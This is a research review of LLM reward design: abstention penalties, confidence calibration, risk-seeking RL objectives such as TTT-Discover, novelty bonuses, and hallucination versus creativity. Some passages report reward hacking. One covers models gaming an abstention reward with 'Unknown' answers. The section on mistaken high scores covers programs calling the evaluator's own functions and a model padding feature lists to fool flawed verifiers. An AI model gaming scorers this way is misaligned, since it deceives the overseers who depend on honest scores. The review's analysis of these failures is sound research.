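With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on DeepMath, a collection of difficult math problems. On another math collection, its accuracy barely changed, even on problems it usually failed, so a model does not always game a reward that it could game. By the end of training, some models were abstaining by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, even though the training was supposed to make them answer.

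Other proper scoring rules can be worse. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, and Damani and colleagues prove that no finite correctness reward can fully offset this. They compared it with the Brier score on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from a set of five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time and got none right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, though, the model trained with the logarithmic score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly.

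### Coverage when answering is mandatory

Che and colleagues tested their reward, with α = 2, on the same mix of trivia questions that had made penalized models stop answering. The model had to answer every question during training. Afterward, they counted a question as covered if the model's reported confidence was above 82%, the answer threshold for λ = 4.5.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

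The smaller model's confidence was still poor. Before training, only 47% of one group of questions cleared the threshold, although the model could answer more than 90% of the group correctly. Che and colleagues also read confidence from the model's internal activity, using a linear probe (a simple formula they trained for the purpose), rather than from what the model said. Their results therefore support training confidence separately, but they don't show that a model can put that confidence into words.

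The training score also must not depend on the threshold. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score flat for any confidence below the threshold, so the model gained nothing by distinguishing a 10% chance from a 60% one. Its confidence rose to the threshold, and decisions based on that confidence got worse. A developer interested in long shots has a further reason to avoid a flat score, since almost all of those proposals would fall below the threshold.

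### Comparison with training on the penalty

In theory, a model that reports calibrated confidence and a model trained to abstain lead to the same decisions, because both should answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the answer threshold. To test this in practice, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with RLCR and applied the confidence threshold that matches each penalty. They compared it with their own Reinforced Hesitation models, each trained with a different λ, on the two hardest levels of MATH.

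| λ | RLCR: correct | RLCR: wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: correct | Reinforced Hesitation: wrong | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation, in points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | +18.6 |

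Reinforced Hesitation did better than RLCR at every nonzero penalty, and much better at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that RLCR uses some of its training to learn a full scale of confidence, when the decision at any one penalty depends only on which side of the threshold an answer is on.

The RLCR model's confidence scale also appears to have been coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% removed almost no answers, but raising it from 83% to 91% removed about 41% of all responses. Roughly 92% of the removed answers were correct, just above the 91% needed to justify keeping them at λ = 10. Keeping them would have closed about a third of the gap. The rest must come from differences in what the models can solve or in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

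RLCR did have the practical advantage of needing only one model for all five penalties. By changing the threshold, Mohamadi and colleagues moved its abstention rate from 0% to 55%, while the rate for their model that read the penalty in the prompt varied by only 8 percentage points. A developer who knows that errors will always be very harmful should probably train with the penalty. For speculative ideas, the relevant penalties are close to zero, and at those penalties the two methods performed almost equally.

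Damani and colleagues ran a comparison that favored their own method, RLCR. They trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to λ = 1. They then told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The test was hard for this model because it had never been trained to report confidence, just as a 91% threshold is hard for a model that wasn't trained for a particular threshold.

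### What stated confidence tracks

Training a model to propose bold answers and report its doubts separately works only if its stated confidence depends on whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence in existing models depends more on whether the model will stand by the answer.

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted correctness and this later choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the rating predicted the choice better than it predicted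 correctness, by an average of 0.16.

This could have an innocent explanation, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly even if they are only a rough guide to the truth. To test this, Kumaran used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, which were a better guide to correctness than the ratings in the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. After Kumaran removed the part of the 10-level confidence rating that these probabilities explained, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

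Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, just after it produced an answer. That activity scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withhold the answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. Changing the activity along a direction associated specifically with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

This is a serious objection for anyone who wants bold proposals with honestly stated confidence. Training a model to put forward more ideas could also raise the confidence it reports in them without making them more likely to work. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance, and the models had not been trained with a calibration reward. Such training can strengthen the link between confidence and correctness. On HotpotQA, the score for separating right answers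 from wrong ones was 0.69 after RLCR, compared with 0.54 for the same model before training and 0.50 after ordinary RLVR. Whether RLCR also weakens the link between confidence and commitment remains untested.

### A separate proposer and critic

Developers can also have one model or agent propose hypotheses freely and another look for their flaws, which requires no new training. *AI co-scientist*, a research system from Google, has separate components for generating, criticizing and ranking hypotheses.

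In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) tested this arrangement in a secondary-school research project. Mistral Large, set to produce more random output, proposed ideas, and Gemini 3.1 Pro criticized them using web searches. A smaller model condensed the criticism and passed it back. After eight rounds, Gemini extracted the surviving hypotheses and rated their feasibility.

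The problems were how to remove salt from seawater and how to break a parliamentary deadlock. Rodríguez Álvarez did 30 runs each of the full system, a direct request to a model, and self-reflection, in which a model revises its own ideas. A valid hypothesis had to be specific, feasible, logically possible and different from the others in its run.

| Measure | Direct request | Self-reflection | Full system |
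|---|---|---|---|
| Rated feasible | 67.8% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Valid | 41.1% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Valid and highly novel | 14.4% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.389 | 0.622 | 0.652 |
| Rarity of the combination of fields (0 to 1) | 0.491 | 0.830 | 0.848 |

The full system beat the direct request on all of these measures, but it did not beat self-reflection overall. It was slightly ahead on originality and rarity and well behind on validity. Even the small lead in originality is doubtful, because the measure is how much a hypothesis's wording differs from the closest hypothesis produced by the direct requests or by self-reflection. To score well, self-reflection's hypotheses therefore had to differ from those of its other runs, while the full system's hypotheses did not have to differ from each other.

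One example shows how outside criticism can help. When asked directly, the model proposed pumping seawater with electromagnetic fields, which moves the water but doesn't remove the salt. In the full system, the critic rejected several ideas based on such fields because they would cause heating or electrical breakdown. The system finally proposed forming crystals of water and cyclopentane, which exclude the salt and float, so they can be separated.

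These results are only suggestive because they cover two problems, a model judged the feasibility of the ideas, and the full system used far more computation than a direct request. They support revising speculative ideas before accepting them, but give little reason to think a separate critic is better than self-reflection.

In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a critic changes hypotheses. In their system, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed explanations for unexpected biological findings and another criticized them. The researchers reran the process from the same opening hypotheses with no criticism, one round of criticism, or up to five rounds. A different model then judged whether corresponding hypotheses from two runs described the same mechanism.

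The first round of criticism changed the mechanism in more of the pairs than rerunning the process did, by 34.5 percentage points. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points, so a developer who wants a critic to influence the ideas gets most of the effect from a single round.

Much of that influence was unpredictable. Without criticism, two runs from the same starting hypotheses always ended with the same mechanisms. After one round of criticism, they ended with different mechanisms in 58% to 76% of the pairs, depending on the finding to be explained. The proposer also conceded 61% of the critic's 332 demands. Byun and colleagues had no experimental results to show which explanations were correct, so they could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

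A proposer that gives way this often could abandon a good but unusual idea along with the bad ones. A confidence report avoids this problem because it leaves the original proposal in place. A critic could likewise attach its objections to an idea instead of rewriting it, although people would then have more proposals to check.

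## Does rewarding the best attempt lead to new solutions?

Confidence reports and critics are ways to handle a bold proposal after a model makes it, but they do little to encourage one. If training on average reward favors safe answers, an obvious remedy is to reward the model for its best attempt instead.

### Between the average and the maximum

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train models to maximize a quantity based on exponential utility,

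(1/β) log E[exp(βr)],

where r is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much extra weight high rewards get. As β approaches 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. For large positive β it approaches the highest reward the model can get, and for large negative β it approaches the lowest.

Suppose one policy always scores 0.6, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first is worth 0.6 at every β. The second averages 0.1, and its value rises with β. It is worth 0.25 at β = 2, less than the safe policy, and 0.77 at β = 10, more than the safe policy. The two are worth the same at a β of about 5.7.

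A high enough β also cancels most of an error penalty, because the exponential of a large loss is close to zero and losing 3 points counts for little more than losing 1. With λ = 3, the answer threshold is 75% under average reward, but it falls to 36% at β = 1, 14% at β = 2 and 5% at β = 3. At β = 3, the idea with a 5% chance of working is just worth proposing. With the same penalty, a novel success has to earn more than 69 points under average reward to compete with a routine answer that is right 90% of the time, but only about 3.9 points at β = 1. Jiang and colleagues did not train models with an error penalty, so these figures show which choices score higher under the objective, not what a model would learn.

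Jiang and colleagues tested whether the objective helps a learner escape a mediocre solution. In a toy problem with 100 options, the best option had a reward of 1.0, and the learner started with nearly all its probability around a different option with a reward of 0.6. With β below 4 it settled on the 0.6 option, and with β of 4 or more it found the best one. Ordinary training got stuck because a common option with a slightly above-average reward can gain so much probability that the rare best option becomes even rarer. They prove that a large enough β always makes the best option more likely. Raising β beyond a certain point, however, slows learning.

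### When answers are only right or wrong

The objective can favor a risky answer over a safe one only if the risky answer can earn a higher reward. Under the usual RLVR check, every correct answer earns 1, so at every value of β, an answer with a 90% chance of being right beats one with a 5% chance. At β = 10, for example, their values under the objective are 0.99 and 0.70.

What β changes in this case is how much each problem counts. The advantage of an attempt becomes

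(1/β) × (exp(βr)/E[exp(βr)] − 1).

With β = 2, a lone correct answer among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 under average reward. (Neither figure includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Jiang and colleagues leave out.) A lone wrong answer among 16 has an advantage of −0.43 instead of −0.94. A problem the model solves once in 16 tries therefore has about five times as much influence on training as one it fails once in 16, whereas average reward gives them equal influence. A problem the model never solves still has no influence.

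Jiang and colleagues trained five small models this way on math problems. Here are the averages over six benchmarks for three of them:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 6.7% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| | pass@32 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 4.9% | 26.6% | 28.6% |
| | pass@32 | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
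| Qwen3-4B-Base | pass@1 | 14.8% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| | pass@32 | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

With more than 256 attempts per problem, GRPO made all three models perform worse than their untrained versions, while risk-seeking training made them perform better. Risk-seeking training did not raise the other two models above their untrained versions. On MATH-500, pass@32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after risk-seeking training, so the drop was about half as large with risk-seeking training.

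In a problem-by-problem comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, among problems with zero accuracy after GRPO, 8% had some correct answers after risk-seeking training, and 3% changed in the opposite direction. Risk-seeking training also made the model slightly less consistent, with 3% of problems going from always solved to usually solved and 1% going the other way. The model also gave more distinct final answers. This is good evidence that the objective limits diversity collapse, but the problems all have known answers, and finding more of those is very different from proposing something new.

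### The cost to the first attempt

Developers can also train for pass@k directly. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why this can make a model's first attempt worse. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, training for pass@k multiplies that problem's usual update by

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

With k = 8, the multiplier is about 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time. On any single problem, both goals push the model in the same direction. They conflict across problems, because an update that helps with a hard problem can hurt performance on an easy one, and training for pass@8 gives almost no weight to that harm.

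Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps. On held-out problems, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. At first, the updates that would have improved pass@8 were nearly unrelated to those that would have improved pass@1, but by step 125 they pointed in conflicting directions.

Exponential utility favors hard problems much less strongly than pass@8 does. Under pass@8, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets about seven million times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. Under exponential utility with β = 2, it gets about five times the weight, and the ratio can never exceed e² ≈ 7.4. This milder weighting may explain why Jiang and colleagues lost so little pass@1. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods that train for pass@k reached a higher pass@32 than theirs (51.0% and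 49.8% against 48.3%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2% and 26.3% against 28.6%). A third method, by Walder and Karkhanis, did worse than GRPO on both measures when Jiang and colleagues tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to its lack of negative advantages for wrong answers, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties help preserve variety.

### Training on one unsolved problem

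Losing some first-attempt accuracy doesn't matter if a model only has to solve one problem once. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) rely on this in their method, TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve and keeps only the best solution. They argue that training on average reward could make the model settle for safe, high-scoring attempts instead of risky ones that might lead to a discovery.

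They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and repeated these steps 50 times for each problem:

1. The system chooses eight earlier solutions as starting points. In the first round these are simple, random or previously published solutions, depending on the task.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, reasoning and then writing a program.
3. The system runs or tests each program and scores the result, for example by how fast it runs. An invalid result scores zero.
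4. An update raises the probability of the best attempts, using the exponential objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it the entropic objective.
5. The system adds the new solutions to its archive and starts again.

One problem takes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

The system adjusts β for each starting point, because no fixed value worked well across tasks. If the reward is 2,000 divided by a program's running time in microseconds, cutting the time from 2,000 to 1,900 raises the reward only from 1 to 1.05, even though it might take a breakthrough. The faster program gets 11% more weight than the slower one at β = 2, and about 14 times as much at β = 50. A β that high made learning unstable early in training, while a low β later in training gave small improvements almost no extra weight.

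The rule for choosing starting points also favors the best outcome over the average. Each archived solution s gets a priority of

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q is the best score reached by any attempt that started from s, and P is higher for solutions that rank well. n is the number of times the system has built on s, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c is a constant. A solution with an unimpressive score can therefore still be chosen if the system has rarely tried to improve it.

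The results compare well with the records of the time:

| Task | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 attempts without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
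| Graphics-chip program, running time in μs (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no single difference between their members occurs too often. TTT-Discover also beat every entry in a second programming contest. It tied the record for packing circles into a square and was no better than the best human program on another graphics-chip task.

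Some of these solutions look unlike earlier ones. The Erdős construction is asymmetric and has 600 pieces, while the previous record, from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, was symmetric and had 95. On the graphics-chip task, the competition's organizers judged the strategy similar to the best human one but better executed. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program warned that a higher benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight. TTT-Discover clearly found new solutions, but several of them extended known ideas.

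### How much the objective contributed

The records alone don't show that risk-seeking training was responsible. On the Erdős problem, simply sampling 25,600 attempts from the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve. Better evidence comes from the graphics-chip task, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method while keeping the number of attempts the same. These are the running times of the best programs, in microseconds:

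| Training | Building on earlier solutions | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Exponential objective, β = 2 | 1,484 | not tested |
| Exponential objective, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |

When the model could build on earlier solutions, the risk-seeking objective cut the best time by 39% compared with training on average reward. The resulting program was faster than the best human program, while the one from average-reward training was slower. When every attempt started from scratch, the objective improved the time by only 1%. Reusing solutions had a larger effect than the objective, more than halving the time even without training.

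Manso's theory of innovation may explain why rewarding the best attempt and keeping an archive of attempts work together. In the theory, a risky attempt is worthwhile because of what it reveals for later ones. With an archive, a model can start hundreds more attempts from one lucky one, whereas a model that starts over each time has to make the whole discovery in a single attempt.

The table covers one task and apparently one run per setting, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. *HarnessTTT* (2026) adds some independent support. It trains a small model to improve the search procedure while the model that writes the solutions stays fixed. An objective that emphasizes the best results again did better than standard GRPO.

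### Paying for novelty

Favoring the highest scores also narrows a search, because the model soon stops sampling directions that score badly now but might lead to a good solution after several refinements. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each word or word piece the model writes. When the model departs from its most likely choice, CURIO raises or lowers the reward for the choice it made according to the size of the prediction error, so the most surprising departures earn a bonus.

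Feng and colleagues compared average results over three runs, using models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Adding the bonus gave better results than plain TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical tasks and equal results on the sixth. The largest gain was on a problem about matrices, where the 235-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Gains on other tasks were much smaller, and they don't report how much the runs varied. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus improved the Erdős result from 0.380995 to 0.380932 (lower is better), but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reported 0.380932 for plain TTT-Discover with a model of that size. Feng and colleagues also found greater variety among the programs, but their measure compares length, number of lines and characters used, so two versions of the same idea could count as different. With the 14-billion-parameter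 model, the largest bonus gave worse results than no bonus on some tasks.

A novelty bonus can reward strange failures. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the bonus only to correct answers. A small text-comparison model compares each correct answer with stored earlier attempts at the same problem, and the bonus is 1 minus the highest similarity it finds. *ExTra* adds the bonus after GRPO's normalization, so the model can still learn from a problem when every rollout is correct.

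With Qwen3-1.7B, the novelty bonus alone raised average pass@1 on six math benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from a promising intermediate step, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Restarting without the bonus reduced pass@16 by 1.2 points. When Hu and colleagues made the bonus five times as large, the full method's scores fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below GRPO's.

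A bonus of this size is too small to stop training from discouraging an approach that usually fails. Suppose 90% of a group's answers are correct, which gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.33 and a wrong one −3. A new approach that works 5% of the time gets an average advantage of −2.83 without the bonus and −2.78 with it. ExTra does help a model keep unusual methods that work nearly as often as its usual one.

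In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) give a bonus to attempts whose internal representations differ from those of other attempts at the same problem, whether or not the attempts are correct. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. On another math benchmark, its answers were less likely under the original model than that model's own answers, while the GRPO-trained model's answers were more likely. This suggests the bonus moved the model away from its usual behavior instead of reinforcing it.

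Researchers can also use the same measure to pick a varied set of candidates before a resource-intensive check. Tuyls and colleagues applied it to computer-generated protein sequences and reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible protein from 240 to 6.7. They judged plausibility with prediction software, not laboratory tests. On math and coding tasks, choosing candidates this way helped strong models most and sometimes hurt weak ones, whose unusual answers may simply be bad.

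### When the highest score is a mistake

An objective that rewards the best score also rewards attempts that exploit the scorer's largest errors. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes this in a cloud-scheduling task. Genuine solutions by Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a score of about 0.01, but some programs went above 0.015 by locating the functions that ran the evaluation and using them to test candidate answers. The researchers found these programs by inspection and discarded everything that scored above 0.015, a filter that could also remove a real breakthrough.

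Suppose those scores are rescaled so that a genuine solution earns 1 and an exploit earns 1.5. If one attempt in 100 is an exploit and the rest are genuine solutions, the exploit accounts for about 1.5% of the total reward, but with β = 10 it gets 60% of the weight in the exponential objective. The training algorithm uses only the scores, so it treats a rare exploit the same way as a rare discovery with the same score.

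The score may not reveal the problem either. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions, using deliberately flawed verifiers for the training and an exact verifier to score the same attempts. Three kinds of failure appeared, none of them visible in the flawed verifiers' scores, and a fourth flaw did no harm. One model learned to list eight features when only three had determined the decision, which guaranteed that its list contained the right ones. A better verifier helps, but according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a strong one still credited some answers that a panel of reference models rejected. *HarnessTTT* adds a separate critic to look for exploits.

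TTT-Discover's tasks are unusually well suited to risk-taking. A program can score every attempt, a partial improvement earns a higher score, and a failure uses up only computation. The model also has to attempt the problem every time, so its success is little evidence of whether it would volunteer a doubtful idea when it could abstain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the method currently works only with graded scores. If a conjecture has only a pass-or-fail check, every failed proof scores zero, and changing β can't make the training favor a promising failure over a hopeless one. Many research ideas lack even a pass-or-fail check that a program could run.

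## Does reducing false statements reduce creativity?

Developers can penalize the false statements in an idea even when no program can score the idea as a whole. Some researchers worry that this also removes originality, because inventing a fact and proposing a new idea both go beyond what the model has seen. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that whatever enables creative generation necessarily raises the risk of falsehoods. They point to temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it makes text less repetitive but also less accurate.

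### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays. Their example is reports of who ate what for lunch and where. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once, then by a standard statistical estimate, about half of future reports will describe lunches that aren't in the data. A model that predicts such reports well must therefore give about half of its probability to possible lunches that aren't in the data. The data doesn't show which of these took place, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly half of the lunch reports the model writes will be false.

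The bound would not apply to a model that repeated only the lunches it had read about, but that model would be badly calibrated. Calibration here concerns how often the model generates each statement, so it could still report its confidence accurately. It would only stop inventing lunches, which would not harm research.

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes error-free training data, no prompt, and at most one arbitrary fact per document, such as what someone ate for lunch. It also assumes that no unseen statement looks much more likely to be true than another. This last assumption excludes anything the model can work out, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to make false statements about arithmetic. They say the same of references to books and articles, which usually appear in the data many times. A new mathematical proof is much more like arithmetic than like a fact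 about someone's lunch, because a model can reason about whether the proof holds.

### Covering everything that is valid

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set up a game between a generator and an opponent. The opponent picks a set of valid strings from a known list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't shown yet, without being told whether its earlier outputs were valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm makes only a finite number of errors for any countable list of infinite candidate sets. But the algorithm does this by generating from smaller and smaller sets, so it may eventually produce only a small part of what is valid. They call this a tension between validity and breadth.

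A simplified version of one of their examples shows where the tension comes from. Suppose the valid set is either all the whole numbers, positive and negative, or every whole number from some minimum upward. The examples so far run from −5 to 100. A generator that outputs only numbers above 100 will always be right, but it may miss infinitely many valid numbers below −5. A generator that outputs −6 will be wrong if the set starts at −5. More examples can't settle which kind of set it is, because any finite list has a lowest number.

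Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most interesting lists of candidate languages (possible sets of valid strings), no generator that writes one word or word piece at a time can eventually both avoid all errors and be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. Under mild conditions, this holds even if the generator may leave out any finite number of valid strings.

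The conflict between avoiding errors and covering every valid string mostly disappears when the generator doesn't have to cover them all. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a generator can eventually avoid errors and still cover a positive fraction of the valid strings. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), a generator can always guarantee half, measured along a fixed ranking of the strings. Even a generator that knows the valid set from the start can guarantee no more than half, because the opponent reveals one string for each string the generator produces and can reveal about half of them first. Avoiding errors therefore doesn't cause the shortfall. If the generator produces C strings per example, the limit is C/(C + 1), or 90% when C is 9.

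But a generator with good average coverage can still have large gaps, such as covering half of all valid strings but almost none on a particular topic. When Kleinberg and Wei require good coverage in every sufficiently large region, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero for some lists of candidates. If the strings vary along two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one possible valid set may have to do worse for another, so the designer has to decide which possible sets matter most.

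Allowing a generator to make errors doesn't reliably increase its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs a collection of candidate sets for which a generator can eventually avoid errors but can't guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the valid strings. Allowing errors at any rate doesn't improve that guarantee. For some other collections, a generator can't succeed with a finite number of errors but can if it's allowed to keep making occasional errors forever.

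These results assume that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also sees examples labeled invalid, it can avoid errors and achieve full breadth for any countable list of candidates. In the number example, learning that −6 is invalid shows that the set starts at −5. Penalties for wrong answers are one way to supply such labels, so in theory they could help a model achieve greater breadth, though a model that abstains gets no such label.

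A useful model also doesn't need this kind of breadth. A researcher wants a few good ideas, but the theorems count every valid string equally, so a generator could cover half of the valid strings and still miss every idea worth having. The theorems also sort strings only into valid and invalid, but a sentence that presents an idea as a guess can be true even if the idea is wrong.

### Three methods tested on programs and stories

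Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce false statements to reduce creativity as well. They tested three, all of which act when the model answers and leave its training unchanged:

- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the next-word predictions of a late layer of the network with those of an earlier layer, and favors words that gained support in between.
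- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Two tests, NeoCoder and CS4, each measured two kinds of creativity. Convergent creativity means solving a problem correctly within its rules, and divergent creativity means producing different or unusual ideas. NeoCoder has 199 programming contest problems and forbids more and more of the usual techniques. Its convergent score is the share of programs that work and obey the restrictions. Its divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. CS4 imposes up to 39 requirements on a story. Its convergent score combines the story's coherence with the share of requirements met, and its divergent score measures variety of wording.

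These are the changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method. The ranges cover different numbers of restrictions.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Llama 1B: up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B: +2% to +4%; Mistral 7B: −3% to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B: +5% to +8%; Mistral 7B: about +2% |
| DoLa | Llama 1B: −2.5% to −1%; Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B: −1% to −0.5%; Mistral 7B: −2.5% to +3%, mostly negative | Llama 1B: as low as −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B: −3% to −2% |
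| RAG | −5% to +3% across five models | not tested |

Convergent creativity barely changed with any of the methods, and the small differences had no consistent direction.

Most of the divergent effects are small too. If 10% of a program's techniques were new, a rise of 12.5% would bring the share to 11.25%. The measures can also overstate creativity, since a program that doesn't work can still score well for unusual techniques, and a story can score well for varied words even if its plot is stale. Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure how many false statements each method removed on these tasks, so the results can't show how much creativity is lost for a given gain in accuracy. But methods designed for the same purpose had opposite effects on creativity, which is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two.

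Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions make a model reconsider its first approach, as self-reflection or an outside critic might, but they didn't test this explanation. To study DoLa, they used linear probes of the models' internal activity and found that early layers predicted divergent creativity better than late ones. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions, so it may remove some of the activity that leads to unusual answers. When they instead amplified the layers most associated with creativity and suppressed those least associated with it, divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without a loss in convergent scores.

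### Separating useful inventions from errors

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces HIC-Bench, a test in which models propose new ideas for 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields. Other language models score each answer from 1 to 5, and people check the classifications. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for both originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contains factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles, and lacks innovation or practical use. Many answers fit neither category.

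The researchers compared a strict prompt that demanded factual accuracy, the same prompt with retrieved documents, and a relaxed prompt that encouraged innovation. Each cell gives the share of intelligent hallucinations, then the share of defective ones:

| Model | Strict | Strict with retrieval | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% / 1.2% | 49.0% / 0.2% | 71.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% / 3.2% | 9.8% / 2.2% | 22.2% / 2.1% |
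| GPT-4o | 9.6% / 1.3% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 18.6% / 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 3.5% | 8.3% / 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% / 1.7% | 4.8% / 1.3% | 10.4% / 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% / 8.7% | 4.7% / 5.8% | 6.3% / 4.5% |

Retrieval reduced both the useful and the defective kind in all six models, as one would expect if improving accuracy reduced originality. The relaxed prompt, however, produced more of the useful kind and less of the defective kind in every model. Adding examples of good and bad answers to that prompt improved GPT-4o's results further, to 21.1% useful and 0.3% defective.

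As Mohsin and colleagues describe, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 did reduce both kinds in all five models that allowed the change. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the first fell from 13.4% to 12.4% and the second from 3.2% to 1.4%. So the conflict is real for temperature, but it doesn't extend to every way of making a model more accurate.

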